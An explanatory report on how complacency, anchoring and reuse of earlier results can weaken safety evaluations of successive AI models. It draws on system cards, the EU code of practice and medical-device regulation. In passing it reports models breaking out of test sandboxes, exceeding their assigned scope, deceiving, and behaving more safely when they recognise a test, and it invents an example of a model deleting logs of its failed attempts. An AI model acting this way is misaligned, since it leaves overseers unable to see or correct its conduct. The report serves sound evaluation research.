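# Complacency and anchoring when the same evaluators assess successive AI models

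## What evaluators do when a developer's next model arrives

AI developers test each new model for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, usually before they release it. The people and teams who do this work, called evaluators, may work for the developer, a government or an independent organisation. Developers normally publish a system card with each model, a report that describes the tests and their results.

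New models now arrive every few weeks. Each belongs to a model lineage, the series that one developer releases, and much the same evaluators assess each model in the lineage. They reuse tests from the last model and remember what they concluded about it, which saves work and makes models easier to compare. But an evaluator who has found nothing alarming in four models may look less hard at the fifth, or look only where the first four went wrong.

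No published study appears to have tested AI evaluation teams for complacency or anchoring. The evidence comes from the assessments that developers publish, from experiments in which people or AI systems judge AI output, and from research on inspectors, auditors and people who search images. The published assessments are the most directly relevant, but they record what evaluators concluded and rarely how carefully they looked.

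### One assessment from start to finish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a typical assessment. Its section on chemical and biological weapons is detailed enough for a reader to follow the assessment step by step.

Evaluators first decide which harms to look for and what result would count as alarming. Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks sets two thresholds for help with weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new kind. The evaluators then put together the test suite on which they will base their judgement. This one included red teaming, in which experts tried to get the model to help with weapons plans,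 and automated tests with fixed tasks, three of which Anthropic had described in earlier system cards. For models that do not advance the frontier, the company may leave out costly work such as uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. It does so because the results would be unlikely to change the verdict.

Evaluators then run the tests. The model changes during development, and developers save snapshots of it along the way. The red teamers mostly used an earlier snapshot that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. The automated CB-2 tests ran on the final version.

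Each test leaves a transcript of what the model wrote and did, and there are far more transcripts than anyone can read closely. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote before it took its present name in February 2025, describes one way to limit the reading. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they suggest a worrying gain in ability, people spend another week or two studying particular successes and failures in depth. Full red teaming, which can take several weeks, follows only if there is a large jump in ability or a troubling result. The institute called this scheme an ideal it had not yet reached, and it did not say how often the automated tests would miss something that the later stages would have caught.

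Evaluators then score the model. Anthropic's experts rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight that a world-leading specialist could offer). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. On two automated virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for a notable score. On a test of designing DNA that gets past gene-synthesis companies' screening, it met all the criteria for one pathogen in ten. Anthropic doubted that this last test is very informative about real biology and plans to drop it.

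The evaluators had to judge the model against each threshold using this mixture of evidence. They treated the model as having CB-1 abilities but decided that it fell short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. No formula connects the scores to that conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the same verdict on the next model but complained that nobody outside could tell what higher number would have changed it. When a threshold leaves that much to judgement, an earlier verdict can influence a later one.

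The last step is the report, which Anthropic writes as an update. It periodically publishes a comprehensive risk report on all its models, and each system card explains what the new model changes. Its reasoning therefore often refers to earlier models. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not automate its research for the same reasons it had given for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, bases its case against CB-2 partly on the finding that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. Such comparisons can be sound, depending on whether the earlier results they use fairly represent the new model. Anthropic does sometimes change its verdicts. With Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

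### Who tests, and how often

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, outside evaluators may check the developer's work, test the model by other methods, or supply expertise and capacity the developer lacks. Mowshowitz's review of Mythos 5.2 covers testing by the UK institute and by METR, a non-profit. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

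That has begun to change. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the terms as much more restrictive than the access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

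Many evaluators have already assessed earlier models from the same developer. METR had taken part in several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. Some of the biologists who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 had also red-teamed Mythos 5, and they rated the newer model's help as equal or lower. The published ratings can't show whether the newer model was really no better at this work or whether the biologists' earlier scores led them to rate it too low.

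Anthropic's 2026 release dates illustrate how quickly new models can arrive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview followed on 7 April, and All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* gives 16 April for Opus 4.7. Anthropic then published cards for Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Sonnet 5 on 30 June and Opus 5 on 24 July. The Mythos 5.1 assessment appeared on 1 September and the Opus 5.5 assessment on 22 September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the newest pair on 9 November.

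Starting with Mythos Preview, there were nine releases in 216 days, an average of one every 27 days, with gaps of 9 to 48 days. The UK institute's most thorough tier of testing could by itself take as long as one of these gaps. OpenAI also works in small steps. Recent entries on its *Deployment safety* page include addenda to existing system cards, one of which adds GPT-6.1 Terra to the card for GPT-6 Astra.

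### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Repeated assessments could mislead evaluators in several ways, which an invented example helps to distinguish. An evaluator named Mara has tested all four released versions of a company's coding assistant. She rated the fourth version's risk at 2 on a ten-point scale. The fifth version has a new fault. It sometimes deletes the log entries that record its failed attempts. It does this in 5 of the 400 transcripts from this round of tests.

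Anchoring means giving an earlier number or verdict more weight in a later judgement than it deserves as evidence. Mara finds and understands the deletions, but she starts from her old risk rating of 2 and moves up only to 4. A colleague who knew nothing of the earlier versions would rate the risk at 6. If the two versions share most of their training, the old rating deserves some weight and 5 might be fair, so only the gap between 4 and 5 would be anchoring. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) reports an experiment in which participants who saw an anchor value gave ratings closer to it than participants who saw none. Their ratings were also generally more consistent, which is a reason not to treat consistency as accuracy. The participants were individuals rating chatbots, not teams assessing danger.

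Complacency means checking less carefully because earlier checks found nothing wrong. For the earlier versions, Mara read 100 transcripts chosen at random and none of them worried her, so this time she reads 20. Her chance of opening at least one of the five faulty transcripts drops from about 76% to about 23%. She will probably miss all five and rate the risk too low as a result.

With expectation bias, a person sees or interprets evidence in line with what they expect to find. Mara opens one of the five transcripts and notices the deletion. Earlier versions cleared away temporary files, so she mistakes it for more tidying and moves on.

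Evaluators narrow their tests before anyone reads a transcript. In a variant of Mara's case, the model deletes log entries only when several copies of it share a task. Her test suite has one copy working alone, because that is where the first four versions went wrong. None of the 400 transcripts contains a deletion, so she could read every one carefully and with an open mind without learning of the fault. Readers of system cards narrow their attention in a similar way. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a June 2026 commentary on a 319-page system card, says it will gloss over whatever had not much changed. This is only one anecdote, and skipping those parts is a sensible way to read a long document, but it works only if the trouble lies in the parts that changed.

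More reading would help against complacency and do nothing for the other three.

### Losing the difference, or demanding more proof

Mara reads each transcript and either flags it as faulty or lets it pass. Flagging a faulty transcript is a hit, letting one pass is a miss, and flagging a sound one is a false alarm.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, separates two things that determine these numbers. Suppose each transcript leaves Mara with some degree of suspicion. For sound transcripts the suspicion varies around a low average, in a bell curve; for faulty ones it varies around a higher average, with the same spread. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which she raises the alarm. If H is the share of faulty transcripts she flags and F the share of sound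 ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve. The table gives the criterion in standard deviations above the average for sound transcripts.

| Mara's state | d′ | Criterion | Hits per 100 faulty | False alarms per 100 sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1 | 84 | 16 |
| Demands more evidence | 2 | 2 | 50 | 2 |
| Sees less difference | 1 | 1 | 50 | 16 |

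Mara's hits fall by the same number in either decline, so only her false alarms show which one has occurred. If she has come to demand too much evidence, her team can change the rule so that she reports weaker suspicions and a second reader sorts them. If she has lost sensitivity, the same rule will overwhelm the second reader, because to get back to 84 hits she would have to lower her criterion to 0, and she would then flag half of all the sound transcripts. She instead needs something that makes faulty transcripts stand out again, such as training, rest or a tool that highlights deletions.

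In ordinary work nobody knows which transcripts are faulty, so a team has to plant some faults of its own to calculate H or F. Even then, the figures would describe only faults that appear in the transcripts. Mara's hit rate could stay at 84% even if the test suite were too narrow to reveal the most serious problem.

The nearest evidence on people who judge successive AI models comes from public votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one, call a tie or reject both as bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1,260,967 votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base averaging 17.1%. Individual voters grew harsher over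 time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. But in the 2024 data, which included most of the votes, voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the beginning.

So voters judged the same model by a stricter standard while their ability to rank held steady, which looks much like a shift in criterion without a loss of sensitivity. Chen and colleagues allow that voters may also have examined answers more closely. Either change is the opposite of complacency. If safety evaluators also became stricter, they would report more problems in an unchanged model, and a drop in reported problems would understate the real progress. But the voters were website visitors judging whether an answer was good enough, so the study doesn't show whether specialists grow more or less suspicious of danger.

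### Fewer problems, or less searching

Evaluators may find fewer problems in a later model because developers have fixed the faults found in earlier ones. Published results are mixed enough to make this explanation plausible. In Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did better overall than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Opus 5. It was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, but less honest under pressure than other recent models. Evaluators who had stopped looking for problems would be unlikely to produce such mixed results. However, an automated audit isn't subject to fatigue, so these results are better evidence about the models than about the people who read the transcripts.

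A team can separate improvement from declining scrutiny by testing an old model again. Suppose Mara's team reported 12 problems in version four and 6 in version five. New team members, who do not know which version is which, now test both under today's procedure. If they get the same counts, scrutiny has not declined and the improvement is real. If they find only 6 problems in version four, the team now catches half of what it used to, and version five may be no better than version four. If they find 9, the team catches three-quarters of what it used to, so version five's 6 problems would be 8 by the old standard, a smaller improvement than the first count suggested. Chen and colleagues did something similar with their voters. When they used verdicts on other unchanged models to correct for the drift, the average monthly rise in rejections fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

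Records of how many hours evaluators spent and how many transcripts they read would also help, because if those fall along with the number of failures found, the lower number is only weak evidence that the model improved. A count of the failures users report after release would help too.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites the company's experience with earlier models as one argument against severe, undetected misalignment in current ones. That argument is only as good as the checks on the earlier models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a common flaw in reasoning about safety is treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

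Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. *Evaluation Faking* (2025) found that models can score as safer when they realise they are being evaluated, and Anthropic lists undetected awareness of this kind among the limitations of its risk report. Re-testing an old model would not expose the problem if newer models recognise tests more often. The team would find the same 12 problems in version four and credit version five with an improvement that appears only during testing.

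## Deciding which earlier results may stand for the new model

When a new model arrives, its evaluators already have results from the last one. They can run each test again, or they can carry the old result over and report it as if it described the new model. They can also argue from similarity. They run a test that takes less work, such as a benchmark of general ability, and if the new model scores no higher than the old one, they infer that the more laborious test would have produced the same result as before.

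An earlier result is wrong for the new model if the changes between versions affected what the test measures. Inferring from similar scores on a quick benchmark that the new model is no more dangerous can also be a mistake, even if the scores are accurate, because the benchmark may not track the danger. If nobody reruns a test, evaluators can't discover an unexpected change in its result.

Evaluators still have good reason to reuse results. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the EU's AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Twenty business days is 28 calendar days, and Anthropic's releases from April to November 2026 were on average 27 days apart.

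The evidence on reusing earlier results consists of written rules, published assessments and, from outside AI, the record of medical devices that US regulators cleared as similar enough to earlier ones.

### What the EU Code allows

The Code lets a developer rely on an earlier model's results if the new model is "similarly safe or safer". The developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model" separately for each risk, so it can qualify on cyberattack risk but not on biological weapons risk.

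The reference model must have undergone a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office, which oversees these rules for the Commission, must have received the report. This condition does not apply to models already on the market when the Commission published the Code in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Under the Code, a developer is assumed to know its own models well.

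The new model then has to resemble the reference in three respects. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities, although the developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not know of any difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially. The developer has to allow a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

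| Duty under the Code | For a similarly safe model |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders | Waived |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Waived |
| Six-monthly update of the report on a developer's most capable models | Waived if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Published summary of the report | Waived |
| The developer's own evaluations | Stays |
| Report to the AI Office before release | Stays, with the justification added |

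Most of what the Code waives is scrutiny by outsiders. The developer's staff, who assessed the reference model, also assess its successor, while people who had no part in the earlier verdict may not see the new model before its release. If complacency is a danger, outside scrutiny is a poor choice of requirement to waive.

The exemption suits smaller and cheaper models better than a developer's new flagship, which will normally score higher than its predecessor and so fail the benchmark condition. The benchmarks measure only what a model can do. How it tends to behave is covered only by the condition about known differences, and a developer that hasn't tested for a tendency won't know of any difference in it. The Code requires developers to evaluate tendencies and to include open-ended testing, so this is a problem only where that testing is limited.

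A reference model can also lose its status, and the developer then has six months to find another or to complete whatever it skipped. Much can happen in that time. On 4 August 2026, eight weeks after Claude Mythos 5 was released, the UK institute reported that the model had gone beyond its assigned scope in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, with effects on real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that the safeguards of the general-release version were off. By the time the institute's report appeared, Anthropic had released two more models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

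Suppose a developer had excused two such successors from outside evaluation because they resembled the model in the incident. It would have until the following February to correct the assessments, and at one release every 27 days it could bring out six more models in the meantime. Under a faster mechanism in the Code, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model can oblige a developer to update its report "within a reasonable amount of time", but the Code doesn't specify a number of days.

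### How Anthropic divides the work

Each of Anthropic's system cards updates the company's latest risk report. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July. Anthropic promises in it to produce a risk report every three to six months rather than with each release. At the recent pace, three to six new models could come out between one report and the next.

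Each report covers every model publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, from either high-stakes misaligned behaviour or automated research. The company can analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. In the misalignment part of the August 2026 report, Anthropic concentrated on Mythos 5 and a system called Model 2, and covered the other models in about a page. It also listed as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they do, an argument based on similarity between models will fail without warning.

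Between reports, the policy requires a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. This gives some protection against a long series of small capability gains. If the company publishes no analysis of a slightly better model, it must still compare the next one with the older model, so the gains add up until they count as significant. But a system card can serve as a public analysis. Once a card covers the slightly better model, that model becomes the new point of comparison, and the protection then depends on the quality of the testing behind the card.

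The requirement also depends on capability, so a released model that behaves worse than its predecessor but is no more capable wouldn't trigger it. Anthropic's recent system cards assess behaviour anyway.

### "Strong proxies"

One of the clearest examples of reuse is in OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, which covers a model that had received small improvements after a near-final snapshot. OpenAI decided that its risk recommendations from red teaming, and from two studies of how well the model persuaded people, still held for the released version. It ran all other tests on the final model. The reused results were ones that needed human participants, which makes sense if the aim is to save effort, and readers could see in the card which they were. Readers had found this harder to work out from the earlier o1 card. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz asked whether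 OpenAI had run its safety tests on the full versions of o1 and o1 pro at all.

The question also arises when the underlying model hasn't changed. The "pro" versions of OpenAI's models use the same underlying model as the ordinary versions but spend more computation on each answer, working along several lines in parallel. When OpenAI released o3-pro in 2025, it published no new system card and referred readers to the one for o3, because the underlying model was the same. Miles Brundage, who had earlier led policy research at OpenAI, objected that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results and had other launches to prepare, it should have said so. He added that lax processes and groupthink were becoming more dangerous by the day.

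Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) did say that OpenAI had determined its safety results for gpt-5-thinking were "strong proxies" for the pro setting, and so had not rerun those tests there. OpenAI still ran its biological evaluations on the pro setting, because parallel computation can raise scores on some tests and the model was close to OpenAI's "High" threshold, at which it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It ran them even though it had already decided to apply the High safeguards to both settings. OpenAI later used the phrase "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro as well.

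It is reasonable to let the ordinary model's results stand for the pro setting. The two settings share their weights, the numbers that training produces, so the model probably refuses or complies in much the same way in both. A determined user can already approximate the pro setting by asking the ordinary model the same question many times and keeping the best answer. Expert time is also scarce. Red teaming for GPT-5 took more than 5,000 hours from over 400 outside testers, and hours spent confirming an expected result can't be spent on other work.

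The case for reusing earlier results is weaker for dangerous abilities than for refusals. Suppose a model succeeds at a hard task in 10% of attempts. A system that runs the model eight times independently, and always picks out a success when there is one, succeeds 57% of the time, since 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57. Real systems sometimes miss a success, so this is an upper limit, but identical weights don't guarantee similar abilities. OpenAI was therefore right to test biology separately. It could have checked the rest of its assumption with little extra work by running a few of the ordinary safety tests in the pro setting and publishing the differences.

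Evaluators need to sort results for Anthropic's paired releases in the same way. In the newest pair, Fable has the stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Results about what the shared model can do without safeguards can stand for both, but not results about what the safeguards block. With the previous pair, Anthropic tested the new model before deciding to keep Fable 5's biological safeguards for Fable 5.1. It chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity, where it had measured stronger abilities.

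Most of the effort saved by reusing earlier results comes from tests that need people, so saving effort is a poor reason to skip automated tests. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that a developer can rerun evaluations under different conditions very quickly. They were explaining how companies can improve their published scores, but safety teams can work just as fast.

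### How much successive models differ

Published results can differ greatly between models or hardly at all. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that is supposed to keep a model away from other systems. Pogorelec (2026) reported in the Help Net Security article *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

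The Mythos 5 result would have been wrong by a factor of twelve as an estimate for Opus 5.5, but the Opus 5.5 result would have been almost exactly right for Mythos 5.2. An evaluator could not have predicted this from the models' names and version numbers, since the two Mythos models differ the most. Anthropic also released Mythos 5.1 and other models in between, so these three figures don't show whether the rate fell suddenly or over several releases.

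In this case, the old result would have made the new model look more dangerous than the test found. That is the less harmful mistake, but there is no reason to expect it every time. Developers train against problems they know about, so those problems tend to shrink, but they don't work to reduce tendencies they haven't noticed. The lower figures also need some caution. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

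OpenAI reported an even sharper change on a test it built after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test measured whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Even a model that fails in none of 100 runs could have a true failure rate of about 3%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to clarify which tests it had built after training and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

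Changes can also go in both directions within one release. OpenAI compared gpt-5-main, the faster of GPT-5's two main models, with its predecessor GPT-4o. The new model handled requests for illicit help better, but it did significantly worse on threatening hate content and on sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual-content failures to be of low severity. It also became worse at putting developers' instructions ahead of users'. On a deception test in which researchers removed the images from questions about them, the slower gpt-5-thinking had a deception rate of 9%, against 87% for its predecessor o3. Evaluators who ask only whether a new model is about as safe as the last one will miss these differences, so they need to decide test by test which earlier results can stand.

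These examples show that a change of tenfold or more is possible between models only a few months apart. They don't show how often large changes occur, because developers choose which comparisons to publicise, and a large improvement makes better publicity than a large regression.

### How small steps add up

Arguments from similarity can also fail when each new model really is similar to the last. Suppose a developer accepts a new model if it fails at most 1.25 times as often as its predecessor. The first model fails in 0.8% of runs, and each later one uses the whole allowance. After n releases the failure rate is

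0.8% × 1.25ⁿ,

which reaches 4.8% at the eighth release. Every model has passed.

| Release | Failure rate | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.25 times, passes | 1.25 times, passes |
| 2 | 1.25% | 1.25 times, passes | 1.56 times, fails |
| 4 | 1.95% | 1.25 times, passes | 2.44 times, fails |
| 8 | 4.77% | 1.25 times, passes | 5.96 times, fails |

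Evaluators who compare each release with a fixed reference model can detect the drift at the second release if they measure the rates accurately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.8% to 1.0% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 35,000 runs of each model. Detecting the whole rise from 0.8% to 4.8% takes roughly 300 runs of each. A team with a few hundred runs per model would therefore see nothing unusual if it compared each model only with the one before it, however long the series went on. With a fixed reference, it would probably notice the drift eventually, but closer to the eighth release than to the second.

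The reference also has to stay the same. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI warned that its comparison figures for live models came from their latest versions and might differ slightly from the values published at launch. A developer that wants a fixed reference needs to store a snapshot of the earlier model and run it alongside each new one. It can't just copy the old score, because tests change too. SecureBio made its virology test harder by switching from questions with one correct choice to questions with several, so scores on the new version aren't comparable with those in OpenAI's earlier cards. A fixed reference becomes less informative if the test saturates, and it doesn't show whether 0.8% was acceptable. To judge that, the developer also needs an absolute limit.

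Anthropic's biological assessments rely partly on comparisons with the previous model. For Mythos 5.2, teams worked on research tasks with the model's help, and graders estimated that reproducing their submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. If the two exercises were comparable, the estimate rose 79% in seven weeks. Anthropic still judged that the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz accepted that verdict but wrote that "the frog continues to boil" and doubted that the method would catch a sudden change in advance.

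The same exercise also scored teams' reports for feasibility, a measure that doesn't depend on any earlier model. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10. As long as graders apply the scale consistently, a 3 means the same thing however many models came before, so these scores are better evidence against CB-2 than any comparison with Opus 5.5.

The European Commission's Code partly guards against drift. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, and the Code describes similarly safe models as having skipped parts of it, so on a natural reading a developer can't exempt one model and then use it to exempt the next. But each time the developer assesses a model in full, it may still make that model the new reference and then disregard another minor gain.

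### What happened with medical devices

Since 1976, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared medical devices by comparing them with earlier ones. For most moderate-risk devices, a manufacturer can show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate, instead of showing directly that it is safe and effective. The predicate may have been cleared the same way, so a device's clearance can depend on a long chain of earlier devices. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced this chain for a metal hip implant that its maker had recalled because too many patients needed further surgery. They found 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades.

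Recall data are mixed evidence of how well the system works. Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that the FDA considered a threat of serious harm or death, and published the results in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2011. Eighty of the recalled devices had come through the likeness route and 21 through the stricter approval process, which normally requires clinical evidence. These counts don't show that a device from the likeness route is more likely to fail, because far more devices take that route.

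A 2023 study in *JAMA* by Kushal Kadakia and colleagues looked at medical devices cleared because they were similar to an earlier device, called a predicate. Devices whose predicates had been subject to the most serious class of recall were about six times as likely to face such a recall themselves. Clearance by similarity may not be the cause, since hazardous kinds of device tend to have hazardous predicates. Either way, trouble with the old product is a warning about the new one, so evaluators need to keep checking what has happened to a reference model since its assessment.

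The comparison with AI is imperfect, and the differences mostly weaken the case for reusing earlier results. An engineer who redesigns a hip implant knows which part changed, but further training can alter an AI model's behaviour in ways its developer neither chose nor noticed. An automated test of a model may also take only hours or days, whereas learning how an implant wears can take years of use.

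### When to rerun a test

Evaluators should rerun every automated test on the version that users will get, because reusing earlier results saves so little. For tests that need people, an earlier result can stand if the weights are the same and the new setting is unlikely to affect what the test measures. If the weights have changed, the earlier result should stand only if it was so far from the alarm level that even a large change would not have reached that level.

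The sandbox results suggest what "large" should mean. If a rate can fall twelvefold between models a few months apart, evaluators should allow for a twelvefold rise. With an alarm level of 5%, they could carry over a well-measured failure rate of 0.3%, which would become 3.6%, but not one of 0.8%, which would become 9.6%. The factor of twelve comes from a single published case, so a team with its own records of past changes should use those instead. Expert ratings don't multiply in this way, so for them evaluators should follow OpenAI's approach to biology in GPT-5 and test the new setting when a model is near a threshold.

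Results carried over from an earlier model should also expire. The team should stop using them immediately if the earlier model is involved in a serious incident. Otherwise, the team could rerun the tests in full for each periodic risk report, running them on a stored reference model as well.

Readers of a system card can't see every choice that its evaluators made, but several signs suggest that they carried over too much:

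- The card doesn't say which snapshot or setting produced each result.
- It gives a score without the number of test items, so nobody can tell how large a change the test could have detected. Reuel and Hardy found this omission in the GPT-6 Astra card's account of an internal test for false statements.
- It compares the new model only with its immediate predecessor, and the predecessor's card did the same.
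- It relies on likeness to a model that has since been involved in an incident, and doesn't discuss the incident.
- The evaluators reran the cheap tests and carried over the expensive ones in the areas where the model is closest to a threshold.

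## Keeping the tests informative from one model to the next

Rerunning an automated test on every new model is worthwhile only while the result could still surprise someone, and results become more predictable as a test is used. Models improve until nearly all of them pass, test questions get into training data, and developers check their work against the same test so often that they end up fitting the model to it. The scores look good in all three cases, so an evaluator who expects good scores has no obvious reason to question them.

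The evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's system cards and interviews with people who build safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a fixed scoring method. The theory of reusing tests is older and grew out of machine-learning competitions.

### When nearly every model passes

A test saturates when models score so near its limit that it no longer separates them. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025 reports results from StrongReject, which wraps harmful requests in known jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's training to refuse). Across four categories, gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe answers 99.5% to 99.9% of the time, compared with 98.5% to 99.5% for its predecessor, o3. With so few failures, chance plays a large part in which model has fewer.

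Suppose model A fails on 4 of 400 requests and model B on 6. Model A has a third fewer failures, but ten failures in all are too few to show that it is safer. If the two models were equally safe, each failure would be equally likely to come from either one, and ten failures would split 6–4 or more unevenly about 75% of the time. Only a split of 9–1 or 10–0 would be statistically significant at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true failure rates of 1% and 1.5%, evaluators would need about 7,700 requests for each model.

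A perfect score leaves open how often the model might fail in longer use. If it fails at a rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 400 trials is

(1 − p)⁴⁰⁰,

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.75%. Evaluators can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.75%, but they can't rule out a rate just under it. In a million similar conversations that would mean up to 7,500 failures. The general shortcut is called the rule of three: after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

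In September 2026 OpenAI tested dots, its always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra, on 151 tasks with misleading hints, and reported a misalignment rate of 0.00%. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 2%, so the two decimal places imply far more precision than 151 tasks can give. The rule also assumes that trials are independent. In another test of dots, an attacking model repeatedly rewrote a malicious email in response to the agent's defences, and none of its 2,638 attempts, made in 100 separate chains, succeeded. If all the attempts were independent, the upper limit would be about 0.1%. But the attempts in a chain build on one another, and if each chain counts as a single trial, the limit is 3%.

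Tests can also saturate far below 100%. On HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 56.5, 57.0 and 58.3. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses, the same models scored 51.8, 60.5 and 64.7. OpenAI believes HealthBench is near a "noise ceiling" and has found that gains on HealthBench Professional predict gains on other tests much better. A test has therefore probably saturated if its scores stay flat while related tests still separate the same models. If the related tests were flat too, the models might have stopped improving.

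Counting refusals as successes can push a score towards the limit on tests of dangerous knowledge. On a test of hands-on biology, Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, or 63%. OpenAI also calculated a score of 90% by counting as successes another 16 questions that Astra refused to answer or deliberately answered incompletely. This is a sensible precaution against underestimating the model, but evaluators learned nothing about its ability from those 16 questions. The adjusted score is above OpenAI's 80% threshold, and the company is considering retiring the test because it may be saturated.

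### When the questions reach the training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where people publish test questions and discuss the answers. A model trained on this material may recall an answer instead of working it out. It may also learn to refuse the exact requests in a safety test while still complying with slightly different ones.

OpenAI suspects that leakage of this kind inflated Astra's score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, a JavaScript engine. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. In one task, it had the description and patch for a vulnerability but failed to exploit it, then recalled a different known vulnerability and exploited that one instead.

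OpenAI also built a version of the test from vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra scored 31.5% on it. The drop may be evidence of leakage, but part of it may come from the scoring, because the original test combines results from five attempts at each vulnerability. If 31.5% is the success rate of a single attempt, five independent attempts would succeed at least once on about 85% of equally hard vulnerabilities, since 1 − 0.685⁵ ≈ 0.85. To identify leakage, evaluators need old and fresh questions of similar difficulty, scored in the same way. They should also test an older model that is unlikely to have seen either set. If only the new model does much better on the old questions, leakage is a likely explanation.

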